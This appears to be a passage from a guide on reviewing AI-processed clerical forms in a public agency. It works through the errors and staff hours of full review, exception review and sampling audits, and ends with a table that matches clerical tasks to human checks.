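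Under exception review, the software flags 15,000 forms, which contain 1,400 of the errors. Staff need 2,500 hours to check these forms at ten minutes each. If they catch 80% of the errors in them, they miss 280. The unflagged forms contain another 600, so 880 errors remain.

Checkers would plausibly catch a larger share of the errors in the forms they review under exception review, because they have more time for each form and about 9% of the flagged forms contain an error, compared with 2% of all forms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when only about 2% of images contain one than when half do.

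Full review leaves 80 fewer errors but takes about 4,170 more hours, or 52 hours for each extra error caught. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Change in the assumptions | Errors left by full review | Errors left by exception review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 880 |
| Full review catches 50% | 1,000 | 880 |
| Full review catches 80% | 400 | 880 |
| Flagged forms contain only 1,000 errors | 800 | 1,200 |
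| Flagged forms contain 1,800 errors | 800 | 560 |
| Staff spoil one in 200 correct forms they review | 1,290 | 948 |

The last row matters because checkers sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one, as the Los Angeles students did. Checkers see 98,000 correct forms under full review and 13,600 under exception review. If they make more than about one in 1,000 of those forms wrong, full review leaves more errors than exception review, despite taking more than twice as long.

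The consequences of an error can determine the choice. Lijo measures them in time and calls the point at which the decision changes the "break-even defect cost". Under the original assumptions, exception review catches 1,120 errors in 2,500 hours, or about one every 2.2 hours.

| Cost of one missed error, in hours | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.2 | Sampling audit only |
| 2.2 to 52 | Exception review, with a sampling audit |
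| More than 52 | Approval of every case |

The estimated harm from an error must include the loss to the claimant as well as the time staff spend correcting it. A lost year of benefits could easily be worth more than 52 hours of a clerk's time, which would justify reviewing every form. But if most of the serious harm comes from errors in one date, staff can type that date for every form and use exception review for the rest, which would take about 2,780 hours in total.

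The agency also audits 1,500 of the 85,000 unflagged forms, which takes 250 hours at ten minutes each. It should find about 11 errors, which suggests that roughly 620 remain among the unflagged forms. The true number could be from about 300 to 1,100. Without the audit, the agency would know only about the errors its staff had corrected, and it might conclude that every error had been flagged.

The agency should repeat the calculation whenever the software changes. If a new version makes only 200 errors and flags the same share of them, staff will spend 2,500 hours catching about 112 of them, or about 22 hours per error. The agency could then raise the cut-off and flag fewer forms, if the audit confirms the improvement.

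### Matching tasks to checks

| Clerical task | Main check | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and routing documents | Sampling audit | An easy way for teams to forward misdirected items |
| Extracting contact details | Exception review | A letter asking the person to confirm them |
| Extracting a date that affects payment or a deadline | A clerk types the date before seeing the AI's answer | A second person settles differences |
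| Accepting a complete form | Exception review | Random audit of accepted forms |
| Returning a form or closing a claim | A person approves every case | A log of mistaken returns and closures |
| Docketing a filing | Exception review | Random audit against the original document |
| Proposing a case's priority | The judge or responsible official decides | The parties correct the list of facts |
| Drafting a hearing list | A listing officer approves the whole list | Rules that detect clashes and missed time limits |
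| Sending routine notices | Sampling audit of the final letters | A named contact for corrections |
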